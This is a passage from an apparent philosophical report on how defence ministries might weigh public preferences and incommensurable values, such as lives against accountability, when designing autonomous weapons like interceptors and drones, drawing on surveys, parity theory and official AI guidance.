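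Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues used a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of choices. For the submarine, the largest group (69% of participants) spread its money over all four values. Another 15% put most of theirs into batteries and sensors and bought almost no human control, 8% put human control first, and 9% bought almost nothing. For the drone there were three groups. The share of opponents in each makes it possible to estimate where the opponents ended up:

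| Drone group | Share of all participants | Estimated share of opponents | Members who bought human-assisted decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly batteries, video and geographical limits | 58% | 52% | 0% |
| Emergency communication | 23% | 25% | 42% |
| Human-assisted decisions | 19% | 24% | 99% |

If opponents in each group made the same choices as the group's other members, about 34% of all opponents chose human-assisted decisions for the drone, compared with about 25% of supporters. The difference is in the expected direction but small. For the submarine, only about 13% of opponents were in the group that put human control first.

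Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the public has varied and nuanced views, and that a debate about human control alone may overlook other things people care about, such as whether a system is reliable, whether anyone can verify what it did, and whether its owners can recover it. The first conclusion is well supported. But the opponents' choices are less surprising than they look, because most opponents did not object in principle. The 33% who opposed the technology include 25% of all participants who opposed it unless it was better than humans at detecting and striking targets, so it makes sense for them to prioritize reliability. The other 8% were opposed even if the machine was better. The published groups combine both kinds of opponent, so they don't show how the 8% chose.

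The tasks also assumed that Australia would have the submarine and the drone. Someone who thinks the drone should not exist may still prefer one with a camera to one without. Their choice shows which version they think is least bad, so it would be a mistake to count it as consent.

### Prices, accuracy and missing voices

The researchers set the prices after consulting experts, which made the choices more realistic but also influenced them. Suppose a participant has a budget of 10 and values human-assisted decisions at 6 points, video at 4 and batteries at 3. If human-assisted decisions cost 10 and the other features cost 5 each, the best purchase is video and batteries, worth 7 points. If the price of human-assisted decisions falls to 5, the best purchase is that feature and video, worth 10 points. The participant values human-assisted decisions most in both cases. The 28% figure is the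 share of people who bought that feature at the price set and from the list offered, so it does not show that human control ranks fourth among Australians' values.

The accuracy figures had a similar effect. Participants who believed that the drone hit its intended target 98% of the time had less reason to pay for a human to check it. They did not learn how often a human pilot would hit the right target, which the conditional opponents needed to know. A drone can also hit its intended target when that target is unlawful. In real procurement, people often disagree about the accuracy itself, so a ministry that announces a high figure before asking the public for its views is treating part of the dispute as settled.

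Some participants may not have traded values at all. The 9% who bought almost nothing for the submarine may have had trouble with the sliders, disliked every option or not taken the survey seriously. They were probably not protesting against the weapon, since opponents made up 33% of this group, the same share as in the whole sample. Others seem to have misunderstood what they were buying. Several people wanted the drone's emergency communication system because telephones had failed in bushfires where they lived or because reception is poor in remote areas, reasons that have little bearing on how a bomber should be designed.

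The two tasks are also hard to compare because only one of the machines is meant to kill people, and because the tasks used different features, chosen in different ways. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues acknowledge this. They also say they tried but failed to consult some groups the survey might not suit, including neurodiverse and Indigenous people.

A more serious omission, in my view, is that nobody represented the people living where the drone would be used. The list of features came from earlier sessions with engineers, lawyers, ethicists and campaign groups. *Value Sensitive Design meets Participatory Value Evaluation for autonomous systems in Defence* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit et al., 2023) reports that participants in those sessions were generally concerned about the environment and about geopolitical and economic stability. These concerns may explain why the list offered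 Australians a seed spreader and locally made parts. It did not include a sensor that recognises surrender or a delay that gives civilians time to leave, though someone living near a likely target would probably have added both.

### Dutch soldiers, civilians and experts

Verdiesen and colleagues studied whether people judge an attack differently when a machine carries it out. In their story about a supply convoy, a drone detects what look like large weapons in an approaching car and identifies the driver as a known insurgent. It destroys the car, killing the four people inside and five children playing near the road. Some respondents read that a human operated the drone, others that it was autonomous, and others that it was autonomous and weighed the pros and cons before it attacked. Respondents then rated statements such as "The actions of the drone respect human dignity" from 0 to 100,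 but they were not asked to trade one value for another.

One sample consisted of 239 people at the Dutch Ministry of Defence, 149 of them military and 90 civilian, and nearly all of them men. The other consisted of 294 civilians whom the researchers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and who were not necessarily Dutch. Besides sharing an anxiety about the autonomous drone, both groups were more supportive of the human-operated one, and they rated the two equally for harm, fairness and how far the attack matched their expectations. They differed on dignity, trust, confidence and blame:

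| Judgement | Ministry staff | Online civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for human dignity | Higher for the human-operated drone | No difference |
| Trust and confidence | Higher for the human-operated drone | No difference |
| Blame | Higher for the human-operated drone | Higher for the autonomous drone |

The same people died in every version, so differences in the number of deaths cannot explain the ministry staff's answers about dignity. Those answers suggest that some people care who or what makes the decision, regardless of the results. This is evidence for a concern that few Australians expressed, though it comes from only one of the two samples. The answers about blame are harder to interpret, because ministry staff who agreed that "the drone" was to blame in the human-operated version may have meant the pilot.

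In *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, the thesis behind the ministry survey, Verdiesen (2017) predicted that military personnel would see an autonomous weapon as just another tool. Instead, the ministry's staff attributed more thought, free will and goal-setting to it than to the human-operated drone. Verdiesen also reports that 32 more people completed the basic autonomous version of the survey than the human-operated one. Faulty software may have caused this, but people who expected a survey about autonomous weapons may also have given up when they saw that it was about an ordinary drone. In that case, the groups were no longer fully comparable.

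Another objection is that the scenario may have seemed more threatening to soldiers than to civilians. A car racing out from behind a mountain range may remind a soldier who has served abroad of real danger, but feel remote to a civilian at home. Differences between the two groups' answers may then reflect how much threat they perceived rather than what they value. This weakens comparisons between soldiers and civilians, but matters less for comparisons within each group, because everyone read the same scenario.

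Researchers at Delft University of Technology later tried discussion instead of a questionnaire. They invited 33 experts on autonomous weapons, of whom 14 took part in two online panels and 12 gave usable answers. The experts came from the armed forces, government, industry, research and a campaign group. In their scenario, an armed aircraft protects soldiers who are clearing bombs from a road, and detects people aiming weapons from behind a rock. The experts ranked six options, discussed the values involved, and ranked them again. The first ranking, from most to least acceptable, was:

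1. The aircraft only warns the soldiers.
2. It asks permission to attack.
3. It identifies the people as members of an enemy group with 99% confidence, using face recognition, and asks permission to attack.
4. It attacks by itself.
5. It identifies them with 99% confidence and attacks by itself.
6. None of these is acceptable.

After the discussion, only the fourth and fifth options changed places. The researchers took this as a sign that talking about values changes people's views, perhaps without their noticing, since most of the experts said they had not meant to change their rankings. With 12 people and no comparison group that ranked the options twice without a discussion, the swap could easily be chance. It is more informative that the experts ranked every option with a human decision above every option without one both times. But they had no budget to work within, and the slower response,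 which they recognised as a drawback of asking permission, had no consequences for them.

In their discussion, a computer vision specialist thought 99% confidence was not reliable enough, while military participants thought it made the system more reliable. The Australians had to rely on similar figures without a specialist to ask.

### Recent American polls

American polls show much stronger support for human control than the Australian purchases do. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, commissioned a survey of 1,976 adults in February 2026, during a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of Anthropic's systems. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports that 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force,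 with almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) adds that 49% supported researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them and 21% favoured deployment.

A March poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which campaigns for limits on AI, gave a similar result. When asked whether US policy should require an operator's approval before an AI-powered system can kill, 53% said "definitely", 20% said "probably", 12% said no, and the rest were unsure. The group's press release, Rocco's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, reports that 75% wanted meaningful human judgement in decisions about lethal force.

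Nobody told the Americans what they would give up under the rule they endorsed, so the contrast with the Australians doesn't show that only Americans care about human control. A rule that a human must "always" decide would forbid Patriot's automatic mode even during a heavy missile attack, and few respondents are likely to have thought of that. In the ITIF poll, 75% also said that AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. At least 54% must therefore have agreed with both statements, and the poll does not show how many of them would still want a human to decide if the machines became reliable.

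As in Horowitz's experiments, support also depends on what other countries do. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but that opinion shifted when people imagined another country developing them. Gallup, which conducted the poll, calls this support "conditional". A ministry could therefore influence a poll's result by choosing whether the questions mention China.

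### Value dams and flows

Even if a ministry has reliable information about what people want, building whatever the majority prefers could mean including a feature that most people like slightly but a few find intolerable. The "value dams and flows" technique from value sensitive design gives strong objections more influence. Designers first remove every option to which even a small share of stakeholders strongly object. These objections are the dams. Among the remaining options, designers favour those that many people find appealing, which are the flows.

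Designers first used the technique for a software company's shared code library, where employees' wish for privacy conflicted with letting colleagues see who had contributed what. *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (Denning, Borning and colleagues, 2010) applied it to heart implants that communicate by radio and so need protection from hackers. The researchers showed 13 patients mock-ups of eight security systems. Patients disliked some systems that would have worked technically, because they cared about their self-image and unpleasant cultural or historical associations as well as safety and security. No single system suited everyone, so the researchers extended the technique to recommend several systems that could exist side by side.

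The technique has no settled threshold for a dam, though designers have used about 7 to 10%, and the choice can decide the result. In a group of 13, one objector is 7.7%, enough to remove an option at a 7% threshold but not at 10%. Among the Australians, 8% opposed autonomous strike technology even if it outperformed humans. If their opposition counts as a strong objection, a 7% threshold would rule out the whole technology, but a 10% threshold would not.

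Dams can also block every option. Imagine that 8% of the people the interceptor affects strongly object to design A because it is too slow, 12% to design B because it leaves the operator to take the blame, and 9% to design C because no human decides at the time. If the threshold for a dam is 7%, the ministry can build none of the designs, while a threshold of 10% rules out only B. Heart patients can avoid this problem by each choosing a different system, but a town's residents must share the same interceptor. Building nothing would also leave them exposed to the rockets.

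The result also depends on who is in the sample. If the ministry surveys 980 townspeople and 20 airline pilots, and only the pilots strongly object to C, the objectors make up 2% of the sample and C remains an option. Applying the threshold separately to each group would prevent this, but it would also give small groups a veto and a reason to exaggerate. The ministry would therefore need to examine the reasons for objections as well as count them.

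### Why a preference does not make a design right

The most basic objection to all these methods is that people can prefer something wrong, and better surveys would not remove it. Suppose 90% of well-informed citizens wanted a drone that never checks for surrender, because checking puts their own soldiers at risk. The drone would still be unlawful, and killing soldiers who have surrendered would still be wrong. The same objection applies to campaigners who cite polls under the Martens clause.

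The objection applies to small choices too. To set the interceptor's firing threshold, the designers need to know how bad shooting down an airliner is compared with letting a rocket through. A survey can measure how bad people think it is, or what they would give up to prevent it. Their answers may be correct, but people tend to care less about strangers, and an accurate survey of their concern will include that bias.

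Defenders of public consultation can reply that the weapon will reflect somebody's values anyway. If the ministry does not ask the public, it will rely on its own staff and contractors, who have no obvious moral expertise and may have careers or profits at stake. This is a good reason to distrust the ministry's private judgement, but it does not show that the public's judgement is correct.

A better reply is that citizens have a claim to be heard whether or not they are right. In a democracy the armed forces act on the citizens' behalf. Citizens pay for the weapons, some of them or their children will serve alongside those weapons, and all of them may suffer retaliation. A minister who ignores them wrongs them, even if the minister chooses the best design. A fair consultation can give a minister authority to build a weapon without guaranteeing that the weapon is morally acceptable, just as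 a defendant can have a right to a jury although juries sometimes convict innocent people. Consultation might also, more modestly, settle ties between designs that no argument can rank.

I think the weight the public's preferences deserve depends on who bears the loss. A quarter of the Australians designed a submarine with at least half its parts from Australia and its allies. If they accept fewer batteries in exchange, they are giving up something of their own, and their preference should count for a great deal. When people choose extra batteries for a bomber over a human who might notice civilians, they are mostly trading away other people's safety, which they have much less right to do. Their reasons can still alert designers to a danger the experts missed, but a reason is not better because more people gave it.

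### Whose values count

Only citizens of the country using force can claim a say in it because it is used in their name. The civilians and soldiers whom the weapon may kill have a different claim, based on what it may do to them, and that claim looks at least as strong. In value sensitive design they are strongly affected stakeholders, but neither the Australian survey nor the American polls included them.

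A ministry cannot easily survey people in a country it may one day fight, and it would not want to show them a secret design. Enemy soldiers who answered would also have an incentive to ask for a weapon that doesn't work. But the ministry could ask refugees and aid workers who have lived under drones about general features, without revealing how the weapon works. It should not rely on its own soldiers to represent everyone, since the Dutch ministry's staff and civilians surveyed online disagreed about trust, dignity and blame.

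Researchers could also use the Australian method to test how much people's choices depend on who is at risk. Half the participants would choose features for an Australian drone and half for a foreign drone over their own city, with the same prices and budget. If far more people bought human-assisted decisions for the foreign drone, that would suggest that many Australians had gone without them because the risk fell on other people.

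## Choosing when values share no common measure

Even if the ministry consulted everyone the interceptor might protect or endanger, and all of them answered honestly, it might not know which design to build. Design A waits for an operator's approval, while design B fires unless the operator vetoes the shot. B stops more rockets, but A makes it clearer who decided on each shot. The ministry could work out the answer if it knew how much accountability was worth one life, but many philosophers think no such figure exists.

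Two values are incommensurable if no common scale measures both. The word comes from Greek geometry, where the side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no length fits a whole number of times into each. But the diagonal is still longer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* points out. Similarly, if weapon design B saved 10,000 more lives a year than design A and its records were only slightly worse, we could tell that B was better without measuring lives and accountability on a common scale.

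The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang writes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) that philosophers use "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Andersson and Hsieh (2021), in *Incommensurable Values*, apply the term to values and use "incomparable" for options. Under Chang's strict test, two designs are incomparable only if neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other relation ranks them. Two designs may therefore serve incommensurable values and still be comparable.

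### The small improvement argument

If neither design is better, they are not necessarily equally good. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz and others have used the "small improvement argument" to show this. Let A+ be design A with a slightly better record-keeping system, which also stores what the operator saw on the screen.

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other overall.
2. A+ is better than A.
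3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B.
5. So A and B are not equally good.

The third premise is plausible because a fuller log is a real gain but hardly settles the choice between saving more townspeople and knowing who decided on each shot. If the premises are true, no single score can represent the comparison. A scoring rule that gave A and B the same number would have to give A+ a higher number than B. Weighted scoring always produces a winner or an exact tie, so no set of weights would describe this case correctly.

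*Compromise Between Incommensurable Ethical Values* (Boot, 2020) extends the argument to larger improvements. Its example concerns economic policies but also applies to the interceptor. B would be clearly better than A if it saved a hundred more lives a year, and A would be clearly better if B saved no more. Between these extremes, B may be neither better nor worse than A whether it saves four more lives or eight. But saving eight is much better than saving four, so A cannot be even roughly as good as both versions of B. Boot calls such a relation "triply not true", because it is not true that one option is better, that it is worse, or that the two are equal.

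### Could the ministry just be ignorant?

One could reject the first premise by saying that one design is better, or that the two are equal, and that the ministry doesn't know which. The philosopher Donald Regan takes this view of value in general. The usual reply appeals to Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in occupied France who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that the choice would still be hard even if the student knew exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him.

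Ignorance is a more plausible explanation for indecision about weapons than it is in this story. Officials who cannot choose between designs A and B may be guessing at how many airliners will pass or how often operators will freeze. The ministry could check by asking them to choose under several sets of assumed facts. If they can rank the designs each time, the ministry needs more tests, but more tests are unlikely to help if they still cannot choose.

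Even then, it may be sensible to check again. Luke Elson, a philosopher at Reading, describes comparing more travel insurance policies after finding what seemed to be the best one, although he would not spend long choosing a banana. On his view, how long to deliberate depends on how bad a mistake would be and how likely more thought is to prevent it. People can die if the ministry makes a mistake about an interceptor, so it should look hard for missing facts before it decides that no further fact would resolve the choice.

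### Broome on vagueness

The moral philosopher John Broome thinks these cases are hard because the word "better" is vague. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), he compares a reddish orange with colours ranging from pure red to bluish purple. Pure red is definitely redder than the orange and bluish purple definitely is not, but some colours in between are borderline. Many philosophers analyse vagueness by considering all the acceptable ways to make a word precise, called "sharpenings". They count a statement as definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening.

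For the interceptor, each sharpening can be thought of as an exact rate of exchange between accountability and lives. Some rates make A better and others make B better, so neither is definitely better. A slightly better log changes the result at only a few rates, so it does not settle the choice. Vagueness therefore explains the small improvement argument without a new relation between A and B.

Chang objects that stipulation can settle a vague question but not a hard choice. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, someone can decide to call him bald, and nothing remains to discuss. But if the ministry decided to call B "better", its officials would still have to ask whether to build it. Defenders of the vagueness view reply that people feel uneasy about stipulating when the stakes are high. Chang answers that the question also stays open when little is at stake, as when a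 teacher judges which of two very different children's paintings is more beautiful.

Broome's best argument concerns choices made one after another. Suppose the ministry compares A+ with B this year and chooses B. Next year the contractor no longer offers the better log, so the ministry compares B with plain A and chooses A. Neither choice seems wrong on its own, but the ministry has ended up with A when it could have had A+. Broome can explain the mistake. On every sharpening, either A+ was better than B or B was better than A, so the ministry definitely chose a worse design at least once, even if there is no answer as to which choice was wrong.

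Chang thinks such losses can be rational, because people need the freedom to change direction. That view is attractive for someone who leaves banking for interior design and later returns to a bank that pays no bonus, but much less so for a ministry, because those harmed by its change of mind include the relatives of anyone the weapon kills by mistake. The ministry could keep a list of the designs it has rejected and refuse any design worse than one of them, unless new facts count against its current design. Broome doubts that an earlier choice always constrains a later one, but a public body has good reason to adopt this rule anyway.

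Vagueness and other kinds of hard comparison may also coexist. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, builds a formal model of value relations that allows both.

### Raz and Chang

Raz holds that options like A and B are incomparable. Reason rules out the bad options but often leaves several acceptable ones, and a person then simply chooses among them. On this view, the ministry does nothing irrational by building either design, but it cannot say that its choice was better.

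In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang argues instead that the options in a typical hard choice are "on a par". Such options can be compared, but they stand in a fourth relation, distinct from better, worse and equally good. Chang's best-known example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal or impossible to compare.

Her argument that they are comparable uses a chain of small steps, and it can be adapted to the interceptor. A terrible version of A that stops almost no rockets is clearly worse than B, so the two are comparable. Improving its radar by tiny amounts eventually turns it into the real design A. Chang holds that a small change in one respect cannot make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. If that holds at every step, A and B are comparable. Since none of the three ordinary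 relations holds between them, some other relation must.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that this resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. If "comparable" is vague, many seemingly harmless steps can likewise lead from a true statement to a false one. Given this objection, the chain does not prove that parity exists. But the objection does not show that A and B are incomparable either, and people who find the choice hard usually think the two designs are broadly similar in merit.

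These disagreements affect what the ministry may do. Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that someone may flip a coin when options are incomparable or the comparison between them is merely vague. When options are on a par, she thinks a coin flip is acceptable only if some outside reason, such as lack of time, justifies it. People facing such a choice should either commit to one option or "drift" into it, which means choosing it for the reasons it already has without putting themselves behind it.

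### Boot on compromise

Boot thinks the idea of meeting halfway is misleading when values are incommensurable. He discusses a biblical example in which Abraham offers 300 pieces of silver for a burial plot and the owner asks for 400. They can split the difference at 350 because both sides count in silver. But there is no halfway point between saving five lives and knowing who decided on a shot. A ministry that cannot rank A and B could use A by day and B by night, but nothing shows that dividing the hours equally gives the two values equal weight.

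Boot concludes that there is no "principled compromise", meaning a trade-off based on rationally justified weights, between such values. Reasonable, well-informed people can assign very different weights, and more discussion may not bring them to agree. He cites studies of healthcare rationing in which people who knew the issues well still disagreed widely about how much to favour the sickest patients over those who would benefit most.

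This conclusion is right about exact weights, but words like "arbitrary" understate how much reason can guide the choice. Boot himself accepts that a large enough gain in one value can make an option definitely better, so reasonable people can reject extreme compromises even if they cannot identify the single right one.

He also allows that a rule might reconcile two values without weighing them. His example is John Rawls's "difference principle", which permits inequality only if it makes the worst-off people as well off as possible. Suppose one society gives its poor, middle and rich groups incomes of 200, 400 and 600, a second gives them 300, 700 and 1,100, and a third gives them 100, 800 and 1,500. The principle selects the second, although it is less equal than the first, because its poorest group does best. Simpson and Müller's similar rule lets an army use autonomous weapons to protect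 its own soldiers only if enemy civilians also become safer.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Rawls's principle is itself a compromise. Under the principle, incomes of 200, 2,000 and 10,000 are better than incomes of 100, 150 and 200, and anyone troubled by the gap still has to weigh equality against welfare. A rule for sharing risk could have the same problem if it made enemy civilians slightly safer and the army's own soldiers almost invulnerable. It would also not help in choosing between protection and accountability.

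### Kozlovski's proposal

In *Parity and the resolution of value conflicts in design*, Kozlovski (2022) applies Chang's theory to value sensitive design, adapting an example about two nuclear reactors. One scores 8 for security and 4 for sustainability, while the other scores 3 and 9. The choice is easy if a security score of 3 is unacceptable. But if both reactors are acceptable and there is no exchange rate between the two values, the scores do not determine which to build.

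He argues that three existing ways to resolve value conflicts stall at this point:

- Surveys, such as those used for value dams and flows, reveal what stakeholders want or oppose, but what people prefer is not always what designers ought to do.
- An ethical theory with several basic values can reproduce the conflict. Aimee van Wynsberghe's approach to healthcare robots, for example, rests on attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness, and a robot may do better on one of these and worse on another.
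- Value hierarchies often permit several reasonable interpretations of a value without showing which to adopt. Designers who hope to escape the conflict by innovation may also have to choose between research projects that serve different values.

Kozlovski proposes recognising that the options are on a par and then committing to one. He follows Chang in distinguishing "given" reasons, which come from the facts and values of the case, from "will-based" reasons, which people create by committing themselves. For example, someone who promises to meet a friend for lunch creates a reason to turn down other invitations. In the same way, a society that commits itself to being green creates a reason to build the more sustainable reactor. Given reasons always take priority, so a commitment can settle a choice only when given reasons leave it open.

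This gives surveys a more modest role. Once the ministry has shown that A and B are both acceptable and on a par, it can ask stakeholders which one the community wants to commit to. Because neither choice would be wrong, the ministry does not need their preferences to prove that a design is right.

However, a survey may be a poor way to tell whether someone has made a commitment. Wang points out that someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and come to prefer Lisbon by thinking it over. The choice looks the same in all three cases. Similarly, an Australian who bought a camera for the bomber in an online survey may not have committed to anything.

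It is also doubtful that anyone can create a reason by willing it. Elson observes that a promise changes the facts by giving someone else a claim on the person who made it, whereas a private act of will seems to make no such change. If the ministry tried to make B the right choice by resolving to be "a ministry that protects its towns", the resolution would look much like an ordinary decision to build B, described in flattering terms.

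Kozlovski's idea is easier to defend if the commitment is public. Suppose the government passes a law that an operator must approve every shot, trains operators for this, and tells airlines about it. Pilots then rely on the promise, and the ministry has ordinary reasons to keep design A next year, which require no special power of the will. But these reasons arise only after the government has chosen A, so they don't explain why it should have chosen A.

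### Who may make the commitment?

Kozlovski's examples include a woman deciding whether to marry. If marriage and single life are on a par for her, she can commit to one and so shape who she becomes, and she will live with most of the consequences herself. A defence ministry that commits to B also shapes its own identity, but some of the consequences fall on airliner passengers, who may die.

Given reasons take priority over commitments, which prevents the worst abuses. If the law forbids a weapon that attacks soldiers who have surrendered, no commitment to national strength can make it permissible. Nor can a commitment justify a design that is worse overall. But officials might call two designs "on a par" to avoid defending their choice. To guard against this, they should have to say what would have changed their minds, such as how many more lives design B would have to save for them to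 consider it clearly better. If the best estimate is already above that number, the designs are not on a par.

Kozlovski admits that the literature on parity has not yet properly answered who should make the commitment. He suggests as a rule of thumb that the people who commit should correspond to the people the design affects. In his example of a social media newsfeed, the company might commit to showing people a range of opinions, each user might choose a setting, or, if the feed affects society as a whole, the public might decide. Following Chang, he also connects group commitments with deliberative democracy, in which citizens exchange reasons before they decide.

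Taken literally, the rule gives foreign civilians a part in the commitment whenever the weapon may kill them. They might deserve a larger part than citizens who live far from danger. But two countries preparing to fight each other can hardly meet Jürgen Habermas's conditions for ideal deliberation. Boot lists these conditions, which include that nobody able to contribute is left out, everyone has an equal voice and nobody faces coercion. Refugees and aid workers could tell the ministry what foreign civilians fear, but they could not commit those civilians to anything.

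A treaty comes closer to what Kozlovski has in mind. Each government that joins accepts limits on its own weapons and gains protection for its own people, so the parties speak for possible victims as well as possible attackers. The arrangement works badly for people whose government does not represent them, and not at all for those threatened by a state that refuses to join.

If foreign civilians have not agreed to bear the extra risk from B, that may be a given reason against B. It might make A better, in which case the designs were never on a par. Consulting the people at risk therefore helps show whether the choice is hard, and is also a way to settle it.

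A commitment, like a survey, justifies a choice best when the people who choose also bear the loss. A town could reasonably commit itself to A and accept more danger from rockets because its residents want a person to answer for every shot. When the loss falls on outsiders, a coin flip has an advantage over a commitment. It gives outsiders the same chance as everyone else, while a ministry's commitments will usually favour its own side.

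### Machines that face hard choices

Similar problems arise when a machine has to balance several aims. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that if human values have no common measure, no consistent utility function can represent them completely. On that view, the interceptor's firing threshold reflects its designers' decision about how to weigh two kinds of error rather than a measurement.

Wang argues that AI systems built to optimise cannot recognise hard choices. Some combine all their aims into one number, which always yields a winner or a tie. Others list every option that no alternative beats on every aim, a method known as Pareto optimisation. But this list mixes hard choices with easy ones. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both appear on it, because the cake offers a pleasure that the other option lacks.

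Chang wants engineers to build machines that recognise hard choices and pass them to people. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, she argues that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts values, and that acting on the distortion at scale leads to misalignment. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes her publicly funded project to develop this approach. *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, reports her view that a machine may predict how a person would commit but cannot make the commitment for them. A weapon trained on commanders' past decisions could at best predict how they would commit.

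Handing a hard choice to a person takes time. Wang notes that a self-driving car that returned every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous and pointless, and thinks the same is probably true of military systems. For an interceptor, people have to face the hard choices while designing the system and setting its limits, when they still have time to think.

### What designers can still do

Designers can begin by discarding any design that is worse than another on every value. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues used American patient records to simulate hundreds of allocation policies, comparing total deaths, differences in access between regions, and how far organs had to travel. They could then rule out policies that did worse on all three measures, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. For the interceptor, this step removes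 any version of A with a worse radar and no compensating advantage. It keeps A, B and C (C is the design that fires by itself within preset limits) because each is best on one value.

Designers can narrow the field further by using a range of weights instead of a single set. Wang suggests a similar approach for AI, in which a system would contain several scoring models with slightly different weights and treat a choice as hard when the models disagreed. A panel of people could do the same. With the interceptor's earlier scores for welfare, accountability and the operator's autonomy, C's lead over A is 4*w*₁ − 3*w*₂ − 4*w*₃. This is never negative if welfare has at least half the total weight, so a panel whose members all give it that much can drop A without agreeing on exact weights.

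Panel members may still disagree about B and C, since weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 favour B and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 favour C. Raising C's accountability score from 6 to 6.2 changes neither result, as we would expect from the small improvement argument. The method's weak point is the choice of panel. A ministry could make a hard choice look easy by appointing people who all agree, or it could include extreme views so that almost no design is ruled out and it can build what it likes. The ministry should have to justify the range of weights as openly as it would a single set.

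Designers can also record what they gave up and why. A useful record would include the rejected designs, the range of weights, the facts that would have changed the decision and the person who made it. If the ministry concluded that the reasons did not favour one design, they should write that down, because calling B "optimal" would hide a choice that someone should answer for.

### What the ministry owes to the value that lost

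Boot thinks a choice between options whose values share no common measure leaves an "ethical deficit", because the reasons for the winning side do not outweigh those for the losing side, whose claim was no less legitimate. Even a fair and thorough public debate does not remove the deficit, though it can give the decision authority and assure the losers that others took their reasons seriously.

A sense of loss does not prove that values are incommensurable. The philosopher James Griffin points out that a loss can be irreplaceable even when only one value is involved. A parent who can save only one of two children loses a child whom the other's survival cannot replace. Boot may also go too far in claiming that either decision will wrong somebody. If doctors choose fairly between two patients who need the same liver, the one who misses out suffers a terrible loss, but it is not obvious that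 anyone has wronged that patient.

The choice still leaves the ministry with duties, which depend on what it gave up. If it builds B, it gives up some accountability, which saving more townspeople does not restore. It should protect operators from being blamed for shots they had no real chance to veto, and the official who chose B should answer to the victims' families if the system destroys an airliner. Compensation would help those families, but they still would not know who decided to fire. The ministry should also keep looking for a way to make B's decisions easier to trace to a person, and reopen the choice if it finds one.

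## How defence organisations settle value conflicts

Officials choosing between interceptor designs A and B can draw on existing guidance and procedures. Several defence ministries have published ethical principles for artificial intelligence, lawyers check new weapons before armed forces use them, and the United States has a directive on autonomy in weapons. Officials can learn from these which values to consider and whose signature a project needs, but they get much less help when two of the values favour different designs.

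### Three sets of official guidance

The US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, wants its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. These principles can conflict. For the interceptor, traceability favours design A, in which an operator approves every shot, and reliability favours design B, in which the operator can only veto shots. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, examine three documents that defence bodies wrote to help their staff apply such principles:

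| Guidance | What a designer gets from it | Main gap, according to Blanchard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense implementation plan (2022) | Six broad goals, with tasks, estimated timelines and an office responsible for the work | No advice on tensions between principles |
| Defense Innovation Unit guidelines (2021) | Questions and worksheets for planning, development and deployment | No criteria for a good answer |
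| Australian method (2020) | A checklist, a risk matrix and, for riskier projects, an assurance plan from the contractor | No explanation of how to turn broad principles into requirements |

The Defense Innovation Unit brings commercial technology into the US military. One question on its worksheets is whether the team has identified the system's users and stakeholders. The interceptor's engineers could answer yes after listing the operators and commanders but forgetting the airline passengers. The Australian method, which Devitt helped to write before she proposed advance control directives, at least assigns each risk to a named person. A minister could use it to find out who was responsible for the danger that operators freeze, but not how many extra rockets to accept in order to reduce that danger.

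Blanchard and colleagues object that the two American documents leave the hardest decisions to researchers, developers and operators, who may know little about ethics. They consider this tolerable in ordinary research but unacceptable in defence. They also cite a survey that asked software developers and students about ethical problems. The answers of participants who had first read a code of ethics did not differ significantly from the answers of those who had not. Survey answers may not reflect how people act in a weapons project, but the result gives little reason to expect that a list of principles alone will change a design.

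Part of the criticism seems too harsh to me, because the same principles cover weapons and software for ordering uniforms, and no fixed ranking of values would suit both. Blanchard and colleagues do not supply a ranking either, and leave each organisation to work out the details with its stakeholders. But a ministry could still say who decides when principles conflict, what evidence that person needs and what they must write down, and leaving this out is harder to excuse.

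### Five choices behind any guidance

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed the wider literature on governing AI and identified five areas where the people who write guidance make moral choices, often without noticing.

Defence organisations' guidance divides a system's life into stages, and the number of stages affects how well the guidance works. With only three, such as design, development and deployment, an interceptor's engineers may have no set point at which to reconsider their decisions when a software update changes its firing threshold. With dozens, staff have to repeat the same ethical checks so often that the guidance becomes unwieldy, and new technology soon makes it out of date. Allies also need compatible stages so that one country can trust a system it borrows from another.

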